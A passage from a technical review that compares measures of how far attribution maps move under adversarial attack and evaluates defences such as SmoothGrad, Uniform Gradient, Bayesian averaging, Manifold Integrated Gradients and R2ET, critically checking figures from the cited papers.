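| MNIST | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

For each dataset, OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks, but an older measure, sensitivity, did not. Sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map among nearby training images with the same predicted class. By this measure, Integrated Gradients was the least robust method on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most robust on the badly trained one. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

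Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures the attribution method independently of the network. A ranking of methods that stays the same across networks is weak evidence for this, because differences in scale between the methods are a simpler possible cause. The formula for OSR does not rescale the maps, so a method whose scores are ten times as large as another's gets an OSR ten times as large, even if its pattern changes no more.

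They also compared robustness with fidelity, which measures whether removing higher-attribution pixels lowers the score more. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had low robustness and higher fidelity. Choosing a method by its OSR alone could therefore favour one that describes the network less accurately.

### Can an average replace a worst-case search?

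An average over generated images cannot show how much an attacker could change the explanation map. If 999 images move the map by 1 and one image moves it by 50, the average is about 1.05, but an attacker needs only the one image. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier measure based on random sampling, which may easily miss the harmful images, especially with as many dimensions as ImageNet has. Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments support this, since their attacks did far more damage than random changes that were at least as large.

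An average can instead measure how much the map varies over the images a user is likely to meet, provided the averaged images represent that variety, as different scans of the same patient might. The GAN's images don't, because all its real examples are copies of one image. A perfect generator would reproduce that image, so the variation comes from the score term and imperfect training. A longer training run or a different weight on the score term could therefore change the average even if the attribution method stayed the same.

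If a worst-case search finds no harmful image after 50 steps, one may still exist. But a researcher who accepts Kiourti and colleagues' main argument can still use the search. They can add a limit on the change in score to the top-k attack and discard every image that exceeds it.

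## Measuring how far an attribution map has moved

A worst-case search produces an altered image with a new attribution map, and the researcher then has to decide how much that map differs from the original. The usual measures can give very different results for the same two maps.

### Five measures on a row of ten pixels

Suppose an image is a single row of ten pixels, each with a score that is its percentage of the total attribution. The attack moves every score one pixel to the right, and the last pixel's score goes to the first pixel.

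| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 4 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 22 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| New map | 1 | 4 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 22 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 2 |

The top three pixels were 2, 5 and 8, and now they are 3, 6 and 9.

**Top-k intersection.** If $S$ is the set of the original top $k$ pixels and $T$ the set of the new ones, the top-k intersection is

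$$\frac{|S \cap T|}{k}$$

Here it is 0 because the two sets share no pixels. The measure ignores the order within the top $k$, the size of the scores and how far each pixel's score has moved.

**Spearman's rank correlation.** This compares the ranks of all $n$ pixels. If $d_i$ is the change in pixel $i$'s rank and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The correlation for the ten pixels is 0.08. The researcher doesn't have to choose a $k$ to compute it, but pixels with almost no attribution count as much as the important ones. In a 224 × 224 image, 98 per cent of the pixels are outside the top 1,000, and reshuffling them can lower the correlation even if the bright parts of the heatmap stay the same.

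**Kendall's rank correlation.** This looks at every pair of pixels and checks whether the one that ranked higher before still does:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Of the 45 pairs, 22 keep their order and 23 reverse it, so $\tau$ is −0.02. A value of 0.5 would mean that three quarters of the pairs kept their order. Like Spearman's correlation, $\tau$ does not depend on the size of the scores or where the pixels are.

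The **displacement of the centre of mass** is 0.9 pixels, from 4.83 to 5.73. Of the five measures, only this one depends on how far the attribution moves, but it can be zero even when the map changes a lot. For example, a map with all its attribution on pixel 5 has the same centre as a map with half on pixel 1 and half on pixel 9.

**Cosine distance.** This treats the two maps as vectors $z$ and $z'$ and measures the angle between them:

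$$1 - \frac{\langle z, z' \rangle}{\|z\| \, \|z'\|}$$

The cosine distance between the ten-pixel maps is 0.52. The largest scores have the most influence on this measure, and multiplying a whole map by a positive constant doesn't change it. Wang and colleagues added it because its range doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which makes datasets easier to compare. It compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other map, so it ignores how far across the image the attribution has moved. The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each map's average. For the ten-pixel maps, the cosine similarity is 0.48 but the Pearson correlation is −0.27.

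### Two formulas for top-k intersection

Ghorbani and colleagues count the pixels that the two top-k sets have in common. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, the share of attribution that the original top $k$ pixels still hold in the new map:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i(\tilde{x})$$

In the ten-pixel example, this formula gives 0.15 instead of 0. For an unchanged map, it would give 0.67 instead of 1. A method that concentrates its attribution on a few pixels would therefore look more stable than one that spreads it out, even if both kept all their top pixels. This would distort the comparison when Wang and colleagues use the measure to compare attribution methods.

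Their results suggest that they actually counted pixels. They combine the scores from four perturbation budgets so that a perfect intersection gives 3. On CIFAR-10, with $k = 20$, a variant of SmoothGrad called Uniform Gradient scores 2.94 under the top-k attack. Under the share formula, this would mean that 20 of the 1,024 pixels still held about 98 per cent of the attribution after the attack, which is hard to believe. Under the counting formula, it means that 98 per cent of the top 20 pixels stayed in the top 20. That is also surprising, because gradient times input scores only 0.51 and the two methods are almost equal on the three other measures, so the 2.94 may be a mistake.

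Their formula for the centre of mass doesn't fit the results either. It numbers the pixels in one sequence, so on a CIFAR-10 image moving one pixel right would count as 1 and moving one pixel down as 32. The average displacements they report on CIFAR-10 are about 1 or less, which looks more like ordinary distance in pixels.

The evaluation script in their released code would show whether it intersects two sets of pixels or adds up scores. Running it on two identical maps would also show this, since a result of 1 would mean that it counts pixels.

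### The case for allowing small shifts

In the ten-pixel example, the top-k intersection would also be 0 if the attribution had moved to the opposite end of the row. Kamath and colleagues argue that the standard measures penalise small local shifts too heavily and so make maps look more fragile than they are. In one of their flower photographs, the top-k intersection fell to 0.04 even though the new top pixels were still on the flower.

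They propose locality-sensitive measures, or LENS, that also accept near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$, so that $w = 1$ puts a 3 × 3 window around each top pixel. The two main measures are

$$\text{LENS precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

LENS precision is the fraction of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. LENS recall is the fraction of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. Information retrieval would probably use the two names the other way around. With $w = 0$, both equal the top-k intersection.

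In the ten-pixel example with $w = 1$, the windows around 2, 5 and 8 cover pixels 1 to 9, which include 3, 6 and 9, so LENS recall is 1. The windows around 3, 6 and 9 cover pixels 2 to 10, which include 2, 5 and 8, so LENS precision is also 1. Using windows raises the score from 0 to 1, its lowest and highest possible values.

For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its window, then rank the averages. This raises Spearman's correlation in the example from 0.08 to 0.55.

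### Results with the local measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on naturally trained networks. The table compares the top-k attack with random noise at the full budget.

| Dataset | Window | Change to the image | Top-k intersection | LENS recall | LENS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | top-k attack | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| | | random noise | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
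| Fashion-MNIST | 3 × 3 | top-k attack | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| | | random noise | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Flower | 5 × 5 | top-k attack | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| | | random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 7 × 7 | top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| | | random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

They emphasise MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where about 40 per cent of the top pixels survive the attack by the standard measure and over 90 per cent by LENS precision, and conclude that the attack makes only local changes on these datasets. They also note that the local scores are always higher than the top-k intersection, but this is true by definition, since $N_w(S)$ always contains $S$. For the same reason, a wider window can only raise the score.

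The MNIST figures don't fit the conclusion well. LENS recall is 0.62, so 38 per cent of the new top pixels are not next to any original one. LENS precision can still be high if the new top pixels are scattered over the image, because then almost every original top pixel has a new one nearby. For example, if the top three pixels in a row of ten move from {4, 5, 6} to {2, 5, 8}, LENS precision is 1, but LENS recall is only 1/3 because pixels 2 and 8 are not next to any original top pixel.

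Small images make this problem worse. On a 28 × 28 image, 3 × 3 windows around 100 evenly spaced pixels cover the whole image. Windows around 100 random pixels cover about 70 per cent of it, so two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would score about 0.7, while their top-k intersection would be only 0.13. Much of the rise from 0.46 to 0.94 on MNIST could therefore come from the size of the windows. The evidence for a local shift is stronger on Fashion-MNIST, where both local scores are above 0.9.

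The attack looks strong by every measure on Flower and ImageNet. On ImageNet, about 70 per cent of the top pixels have no counterpart within three rows and three columns, so small shifts can't explain the damage.

Kamath and colleagues also blame the tendency of top pixels to cluster in one part of the image. To spread them out, they repeatedly pick the highest-scoring remaining pixel and exclude its neighbourhood, until they have $k$ "diverse" pixels. In one flower photograph, combining this with a 5 × 5 window raised the score from 0.14 to 0.95.

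But spreading out the pixels also makes their windows cover more of the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 diverse pixels at random positions, with 7 × 7 windows, would cover about three quarters of it, so two unrelated maps could score around 0.75. After the top-k attack, the diverse versions of LENS recall and precision were 0.73 and 0.75, which is little evidence that the attacked map still resembles the original.

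### Is random noise as strong as an attack?

Kamath and colleagues claim that, under the existing measures, random noise can be as strong as the established attacks. In support, their appendix compares adding a fresh random pattern to each image with adding the same random pattern to every image. On MNIST, the shared pattern changed the attribution maps more, with 59 per cent of the top 100 pixels remaining in the top 100, compared with 75 per cent for the fresh patterns. The two were almost equal on Fashion-MNIST, and the shared pattern had less effect on traffic signs and flowers.

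The claim as stated is too strong. The comparison doesn't include the top-k attack, but later results do, and in them the top-k attack lowers the intersection more than random noise on every dataset and network for which both are listed. Noise lowers it more than the mass-centre attack only on the naturally trained Fashion-MNIST network, where the intersection is 0.54 with noise and 0.56 with the attack.

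Their more modest point, that a low intersection can be misleading, is better supported. On ImageNet, random noise removes more than two thirds of the top 1,000 pixels, but 85 per cent of the new top pixels are close to an old one. This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' observation that noise leaves the overall shape of the map much the same. LENS also separates noise from the attack more clearly than intersection does on ImageNet. It gives about 0.85 for noise and 0.3 for the attack, compared with 0.31 and 0.05 for intersection. On MNIST, LENS precision hardly separates them.

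One MNIST example counts against the new measure, LENS. Kamath and colleagues show two maps after random noise and judge the second to be visibly more different from the original. The top-k intersections are consistent with that judgment, at 0.68 for the first map and 0.62 for the second. But the second map gets a slightly better LENS score, 1.0 compared with 0.99.

They also ran a survey in which people saw a flower photograph with two maps, one from the original image and one from an altered copy, without knowing which was which. For two images altered by the top-k attack, 70 and 81 per cent of the answers counted as agreeing with LENS, compared with 94 per cent for an image with random noise.

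The way the answers were grouped weakens this evidence. An answer counted for LENS if the person found the maps similar, said that both explained the image well but were dissimilar, or said that only the altered map explained it well. People who gave either of the last two answers saw a difference between the maps. The survey therefore suggests that altered maps often still seem plausible to people, not that they look the same. The survey was also probably small, since the percentages fit 27 answers for each attacked image and 31 for the noisy one.

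### When a small shift matters

Suppose pixels 2, 5 and 8 in the ten-pixel row are blood vessels, each one pixel wide, in a photograph of a retina. After the shift, the top three pixels are all in the tissue between them. A physician would draw a different conclusion from the new map, but both LENS scores are still 1. With the 7 × 7 windows used for ImageNet, all the top pixels on a structure three pixels wide could move off it without lowering the score.

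*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) defends tolerating small shifts because neighbouring pixels probably belong to the same feature or object. That is reasonable in the middle of a large object but wrong at its edge. Kamath and colleagues don't measure how often the shifts cross an edge. A researcher with an outline of the object could check this by comparing the share of attribution inside the outline before and after the attack.

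Repetto and colleagues point out that no standard measure of similarity between maps exists, and they use several. When they applied natural disturbances such as JPEG compression to medical images, the attribution method that looked most robust depended on the measure. Some methods kept highlighting the same regions, while others kept the scores of individual pixels more stable.

The exact top $k$ matters most when users see only a short list of features. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, give an example with six features: savings, income, education, spouse, race and age. The first three have the highest scores. One altered explanation keeps the same top three. Another is slightly closer to the original in Euclidean distance but replaces "income" with "spouse" in the top three, so an applicant refused a loan would see a different reason. In their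 image example, the map closer in Euclidean distance kept only 36 per cent of the original top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92 per cent.

LENS would not help with the list. "Spouse" comes right after "education", so with $w = 1$ the changed top three would get a perfect score, even though the order of features in a table is arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues designed their measures for images, where the distance between features is meaningful.

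### Matching the measure to the attack

The top-k attack minimises the share of attribution on the original top $k$ pixels. Top-k intersection measures nearly the same quantity, or exactly the same quantity when computed with Wang and colleagues' share formula. A low score therefore shows that the attack met its objective but gives little information about the rest of the map.

If a user relies on the top $k$ pixels, a worst-case test should target them. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that attacks that maximise the distance between maps change the top features less effectively than attacks aimed at the ranking.

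The choice of metric does affect comparisons between attacks, though. On ImageNet, the top-k attack is stronger than the mass-centre attack by top-k intersection (0.05 versus 0.09) and LENS recall (0.28 versus 0.40), where lower scores mean a stronger attack. The mass-centre attack is stronger by LENS precision (0.21 versus 0.32).

It also means that the LENS scores are not worst-case scores, because the attack optimized a different objective. Kamath and colleagues tried making LENS precision the objective, but the new attack was weaker than the original, even when measured by LENS precision. They conclude that attacking local measures may need fundamentally different ideas. The new attack may have been weaker because a count of nearby pixels, like top-k intersection, gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Until someone finds a better search method, a high LENS score could reflect either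 a weak attack or a stable map.

The manipulate attack aims for a particular new map, so its result must be compared with that target as well as with the original. Suppose the target is the new map in the ten-pixel table, whose top three pixels are 3, 6 and 9. One attack reproduces the target exactly, and another shifts every score in the original map one pixel to the left, so that the top three are 1, 4 and 7. Both results have a top-k intersection of 0 with the original and a cosine distance of 0.52 from it. The first has a top-k intersection of 1 with the target, while the second has 0.

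A researcher testing the manipulate attack therefore needs a second score that measures how close the original and new maps each are to the target.

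## Attribution methods tested under both attacks

To find out which attribution methods are hardest to attack, Wang and colleagues ran the top-k and manipulate attacks on gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient. Both attacks used the same naturally trained networks and perturbation budgets, and each ran for 50 steps. The network was a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and Flower, and a pre-trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

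### Uniform Gradient

Uniform Gradient differs from SmoothGrad only in the noise, which comes from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one:

$$\mathrm{UG}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim U(x, r)}\left[ \frac{\partial S_c(z)}{\partial z} \right]$$

The copies are uniformly distributed within the radius $r$. The idea comes from Laplacian smoothing, a computer graphics method that evens out a bumpy surface by replacing each point with an average of its neighbours.

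Smoothing has no effect if the radius is too small. In the two-pixel network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, suppose each pixel of the image $(0.51, 0.49)$ varies by up to 0.1. The first pixel is larger in 59.5 per cent of the copies, so the map is $(0.595, 0.405)$. If each pixel varies by at most 0.01, the second pixel never exceeds the first, so the map is $(1, 0)$, the same as without smoothing. The attack from the earlier sections still flips this map completely.

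Wang and colleagues used a radius of 4 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 and Flower. For ImageNet they used 20 per cent of the image's range of pixel values, which is 51 for an image that uses the full scale. Their largest attack budget was 16, which is four times the radius of 4 but less than a third of 51.

### One score for four budgets

Wang and colleagues plot each measure against the base-2 logarithm of the budget, which runs from 1 to 4 as the budget rises from 2 to 16, and report the area under the curve. If $m(\epsilon)$ is the average result at budget $\epsilon$ and straight lines connect the four points, the area is

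$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, m(2) + m(4) + m(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(16)$$

A measure that stays at 1 for every budget therefore scores 3, and dividing any score by 3 gives an average over the budgets.

The area does not show how a method behaves at a particular budget. A method whose top-k intersection falls from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has an area of 1.2, the same as a method whose intersection stays at 0.4. At a budget of 16, however, the first method keeps 10 per cent of its top pixels and the second keeps 40 per cent.

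### Results on ImageNet

A stable map has high top-k intersection and rank correlation, a small shift in the centre of mass, and low cosine distance.

| Measure | Attack | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | top-k | 0.73 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| | manipulate | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Rank correlation | top-k | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 2.15 |
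| | manipulate | 1.73 | 1.89 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| Shift in centre of mass | top-k | 22.45 | 14.17 | 9.74 | 5.81 |
| | manipulate | 21.98 | 14.36 | 8.26 | 5.48 |
| Cosine distance | top-k | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| | manipulate | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row. On average across the budgets, the top-k attack left 24 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels in place for gradient times input and 51 per cent for Uniform Gradient.

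The two smoothing methods may be even more stable than they appear from these figures. Each map averages only 50 noisy copies, so two maps of the same unaltered image differ slightly unless the program reuses the same noise. Part of the measured change could come from this randomness rather than the attack.

### Why the two attacks nearly tie

The top-k and manipulate attacks each produced the lower top-k intersection in six of the twelve comparisons, which covered three datasets and four attribution methods. The top-k attack therefore showed no advantage on this measure, even though it targets the pixels that the measure counts.

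The shared budget and number of steps partly explain this. Both attacks search the same set of images for one whose map differs from the original, and Wang and colleagues score them only on that difference. Moving attribution onto a target elsewhere in the image also takes it away from the original top pixels.

Both attacks may also have been weak. The comparison had no random-noise control, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the attacks' search for harmful changes. Integrated Gradients kept 35 per cent of its top 1,000 pixels on average. In the ImageNet experiment by Kamath and colleagues, it kept 31 per cent under random noise with a budget of 8, but only 5 per cent under a longer top-k attack. The two experiments used different networks and budgets, so their results are only roughly comparable, but 50 attack steps may do little more damage than random noise. If so, the two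 attacks would get similar scores.

The tie does not show that the two attacks achieve their goals equally well, because Wang and colleagues report neither the match with a target map nor the change in output. The manipulate attack could have scored 0.72 by scrambling the map without producing anything like the target.

### The smaller images

On CIFAR-10 and Flower, the best method depends on the measure.

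| Dataset and measure | Attack | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-k intersection | top-k | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 2.94 |
| | manipulate | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine distance | top-k | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| | manipulate | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Flower, top-k intersection | top-k | 0.97 | 1.39 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
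| | manipulate | 1.08 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 2.03 |
| Flower, cosine distance | top-k | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| | manipulate | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues label the Flower cosine distances as a second set of rank correlations, evidently by mistake.

Uniform Gradient's intersection of 2.94 on CIFAR-10 looks doubtful next to its other scores, such as a cosine distance of 0.67. The intersection also stays between 2.94 and 2.98 for both attacks and all four ways of training the network, although the other methods' scores vary widely. This looks like a fault in the calculation. On Flower, Uniform Gradient again has the best intersection, but its cosine distance is close to that of gradient times input and its centre of mass moves further than any other method's. Its intersection on both datasets is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

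Wang and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does better on small images and Uniform Gradient on large ones, and suggest studying the role of image size. But the amount of noise also differed between small and large images. If each pixel value varies independently, Uniform Gradient's radius of 4 on small images gives a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with about 25 for SmoothGrad. On ImageNet, the standard deviations are about 29 for Uniform Gradient and 51 for SmoothGrad. Uniform Gradient may do badly on small images because it barely smooths them. Using the same noise on every dataset could show whether image size or noise explains the results.

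Integrated Gradients had the highest rank correlation on both small datasets under both attacks, and SmoothGrad had the lowest on CIFAR-10. Averaging over noisy copies gave a consistent advantage only on ImageNet.

### Averaging over many networks

Another way to smooth a map is to average maps across networks instead of images. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than one fixed set. To explain a prediction, a program draws many sets of weights, computes a map with each, and averages the maps. Carbone and colleagues tested whether this averaging makes maps from layer-wise relevance propagation harder to change.

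They had a theoretical reason to expect this. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, roughly a curved surface. Training data determines how a network's output changes along this surface but barely constrains how it changes off the surface. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every realistic image and have opposite gradients in the directions leading away from the surface. Carbone and colleagues prove that these gradients cancel out on average, given unlimited training data, infinitely wide networks and no prior preference between such pairs. The averaged map then depends only on how the output changes along the surface.

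Each experiment attacked 500 test images, measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels still ranked highest afterward, and compared the result with that of a single network of the same design.

| Attack | Dataset | Network | Top pixels compared | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top-k | MNIST | convolutional | 20% | 10 |
| target-region | Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 20% | 10 |
| manipulate | MNIST | fully connected | 60% | 10 |

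With 100 sets of weights, the Bayesian maps were more stable under all three attacks. Carbone and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers. They do give numbers, however, for one MNIST image under an ordinary adversarial attack that failed to change the label. Of the top 30 per cent of pixels in each map, 46 per cent stayed the same for the single network and 68 per cent for the Bayesian one.

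The tests were mild. They used ten steps, while Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,500 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The top-k attack's step size of 0.5 is the same number Ghorbani and colleagues used on the 0–255 scale. If the MNIST values run from 0 to 1, as the limit of 0.2 on the ordinary adversarial attacks suggests, one such step covers half the scale. Under a budget of 0.2, it would move every pixel value with a nonzero derivative straight to the limit, so the search could not make fine adjustments.

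Another problem is that the result for the manipulate attack is based on comparing sets that each contain 60 per cent of the pixels. Any two such sets share at least a third of their members, and two unrelated sets share 60 per cent on average. An MNIST digit covers far less than 60 per cent of the image, and layer-wise relevance propagation gives black pixels a score of 0, so most of the "top" pixels before the attack are background pixels tied at 0. A better test would compare only the pixels on the digit and measure how close the map came to the target.

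The networks, datasets and shares of pixels differ, so the results can't show which attack is stronger. They also don't show whether the method would work on large photographs. Carbone and colleagues left out ImageNet because training a Bayesian network on it would take too much computation. On CIFAR-10, they tried only ordinary adversarial attacks, and the improvement was modest.

### Integrated Gradients along a curved path

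Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) also start from the idea that realistic images lie on a curved surface, but in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* they change the attribution method instead of the network. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a black image to the photograph, and most images on that line are unrealistically dim copies of the photograph. The gradients there may be erratic because the network never saw such images in training. Manifold Integrated Gradients instead follows a path of more realistic images.

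To find the path, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. Their codes have 9,216 numbers, a twelfth as many as the images. A search then looks for the path between the code of the black image and the code of the photograph along which the decoded image changes as little as possible in total. If $\gamma(t)$ is the decoded image at point $t$ on this path, pixel $i$ gets the score

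$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(t))}{\partial \gamma_i(t)} \, \frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt} \, dt$$

On a straight line this is the formula for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Zaher and colleagues define the top-k and manipulate attacks but report results only for the manipulate attack. They measured the structural similarity between attribution maps before and after the attack, using photographs of pets and flowers. "Smoothed" refers to Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

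| Dataset | Network | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| | InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Flowers | VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| | InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The differences are large, but the attack targeted only ordinary Integrated Gradients. The other two columns show how the same altered images affected methods it did not target. A fair test would attack the manifold method directly, by differentiating through the autoencoder and the path search. That would take a lot of computation, since the search can take 300 rounds for a single map, but the attack might still succeed. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could exploit weaknesses they did not address.

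The autoencoder may also account for much of the method's robustness. The path ends at the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image rather than the image itself, and the reconstruction can lose the attacker's small changes. Comparing the method with ordinary Integrated Gradients applied to the reconstruction of the altered image would show how much the curved path adds.

Zaher and colleagues measured infidelity, the average squared error when a map's scores are used to predict how the network's output changes after the image is disturbed. On the pet photographs, infidelity was 7.65 for Integrated Gradients, 4.30 for the smoothed version and 1.86 for the manifold version, so the manifold version did not gain its extra stability by ignoring the network.

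### Attacking the ranking or the distance

An attacker who wants to change the top features can aim at them directly or try to move the whole map as far as possible. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen and colleagues compare these two aims. Their ranking attack reduces the gaps between the scores of the original top $k$ features, $B$, and those of all other features:

$$\sum_{i \in B} \sum_{j \notin B} \big( I_i(\tilde{x}) - I_j(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

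Suppose the scores of all $n$ features are at least 0 and add up to 1, and the scores of the features in $B$ add up to $T$. Then this sum is $(n-k)T - k(1-T) = nT - k$. Reducing it is the same as reducing $T$, so on such maps the ranking attack has the same objective as the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues.

The distance attack increases the squared distance from the original map. Unlike the manipulate attack, it has no target map. The table shows what percentage of the top $k$ features stayed in the top $k$ on ordinary networks.

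| Data | Features | k | Ranking attack | Distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (records of people) | 28 | 8 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Bank (records of people) | 18 | 8 | 83.0 | 94.0 |
| COMPAS (records of people) | 16 | 8 | 84.2 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 50 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 50 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| ROCT (retinal scans) | 512 neurons | 50 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 6,555 | 50 | 45.5 | 81.1 |
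| BP (brain networks) | 3,240 | 50 | 69.4 | 88.9 |

The distance attack can move an attribution map far from the original without changing the ranking of the features, for example by raising the highest score from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowering the lowest ones. On COMPAS, the attack displaced almost none of the top features, so anyone who used only this attack would have thought the explanations were safe.

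For images, the ranking attack leads by only 5 points on MNIST and less than 2 on CIFAR-10, possibly because many pixels have nearly equal scores, so almost any large change to the map reorders the ones near the cutoff. This fits the near-tie in Wang and colleagues' results, although they used a different second attack.

Chen and colleagues also ran both attacks on networks with various defences. On all the data except the retinal scans, the ranking attack did more damage in 68 of 69 cases and tied in the other. On the retinal scans, where the scores are for neurons inside the network instead of pixels, the distance attack did more damage to eight of the nine networks. The claim that more than half the models keep at least 90 per cent of their top features under the distance attack holds for the three datasets of records (23 of 33 cases) but not for all the data together (31 of 78).

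*eXIAA* (2025) uses "top-k" in yet another sense, for the share of positive features that its attack inserts into an image, from 1 to 80 per cent. These features come from other images, belonging to the runner-up class. On ImageNet, raising the share improved the attack quickly at first and then made little further difference.

The ranking attack also gives another comparison of attribution methods. The table shows the percentage of top features that survived it on ordinary networks.

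| Data | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 94.0 | 71.8 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 39.0 | 56.9 |
| BP | 69.4 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

No method is the most robust on all data. Chen and colleagues say that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients generally make explanations more robust, but SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient on both kinds of brain network, and Integrated Gradients did worse than the plain gradient on Adult and BP. Integrated Gradients was much more robust than SmoothGrad on MNIST but less robust on ImageNet.

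### Training a network to keep its ranking

Chen and colleagues' own remedy, R2ET, changes how the network learns. It starts from what an attacker needs to do to make feature $j$ overtake feature $i$. Let $h_{ij} = I_i - I_j$ be the gap between their scores. If the second derivatives stay about the same near the image, the image has to move a Euclidean distance of at least

$$\frac{h_{ij}}{\|\nabla I_i - \nabla I_j\|}$$

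With a gap of 0.2 and a denominator of 10, the distance is 0.02. Doubling the gap or halving the denominator makes it 0.04. Reducing the curvature shrinks the denominator, but this may not increase the distance if the gap shrinks too, as it does in the two-pixel network with $\beta = 1$.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, an earlier version of the work, first measure stability as the chance that one feature stays ahead of another between the original image and an altered one. This count of flips gives training no useful gradient, so they replace it with the average gap, which they call thickness. Computing the thickness exactly would require many altered images for every training image. They instead derive a lower bound that needs only the original, and train the network to minimise

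$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \in B} \sum_{j \notin B} h_{ij} + \lambda_2 \|H\|$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second rewards wide gaps and the third penalises a large Hessian, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ respectively. No one has to specify which features should matter, because $B$ comes from the network's own ranking in the previous round of training. The two extra terms require two more backward passes per training image, while training on attacked images can require a 40-step search for each.

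Chen and colleagues tested the two terms separately. The table gives the percentage of top features that survived the ranking attack on gradient maps.

| Data | Ordinary training | Gap term only | Hessian term only | Both (R2ET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.0 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 100.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 |

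The ADHD results support the theory best, since the two terms together did much better than either alone. On the images, nearly all the improvement came from the Hessian term, and on CIFAR-10 the gap term hardly helped. A variant that compares only pairs of features close to the cutoff reached 78.0 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the Hessian term alone. On Bank, full R2ET did worse than ordinary training, while the gap term alone preserved every top feature.

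Chen and colleagues recommend leaving out the Hessian term for data with few features and keeping it for data with many. They arrived at this rule after seeing the results on these eight datasets, so it needs testing on others.

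## Testing models trained or certified to keep their maps stable

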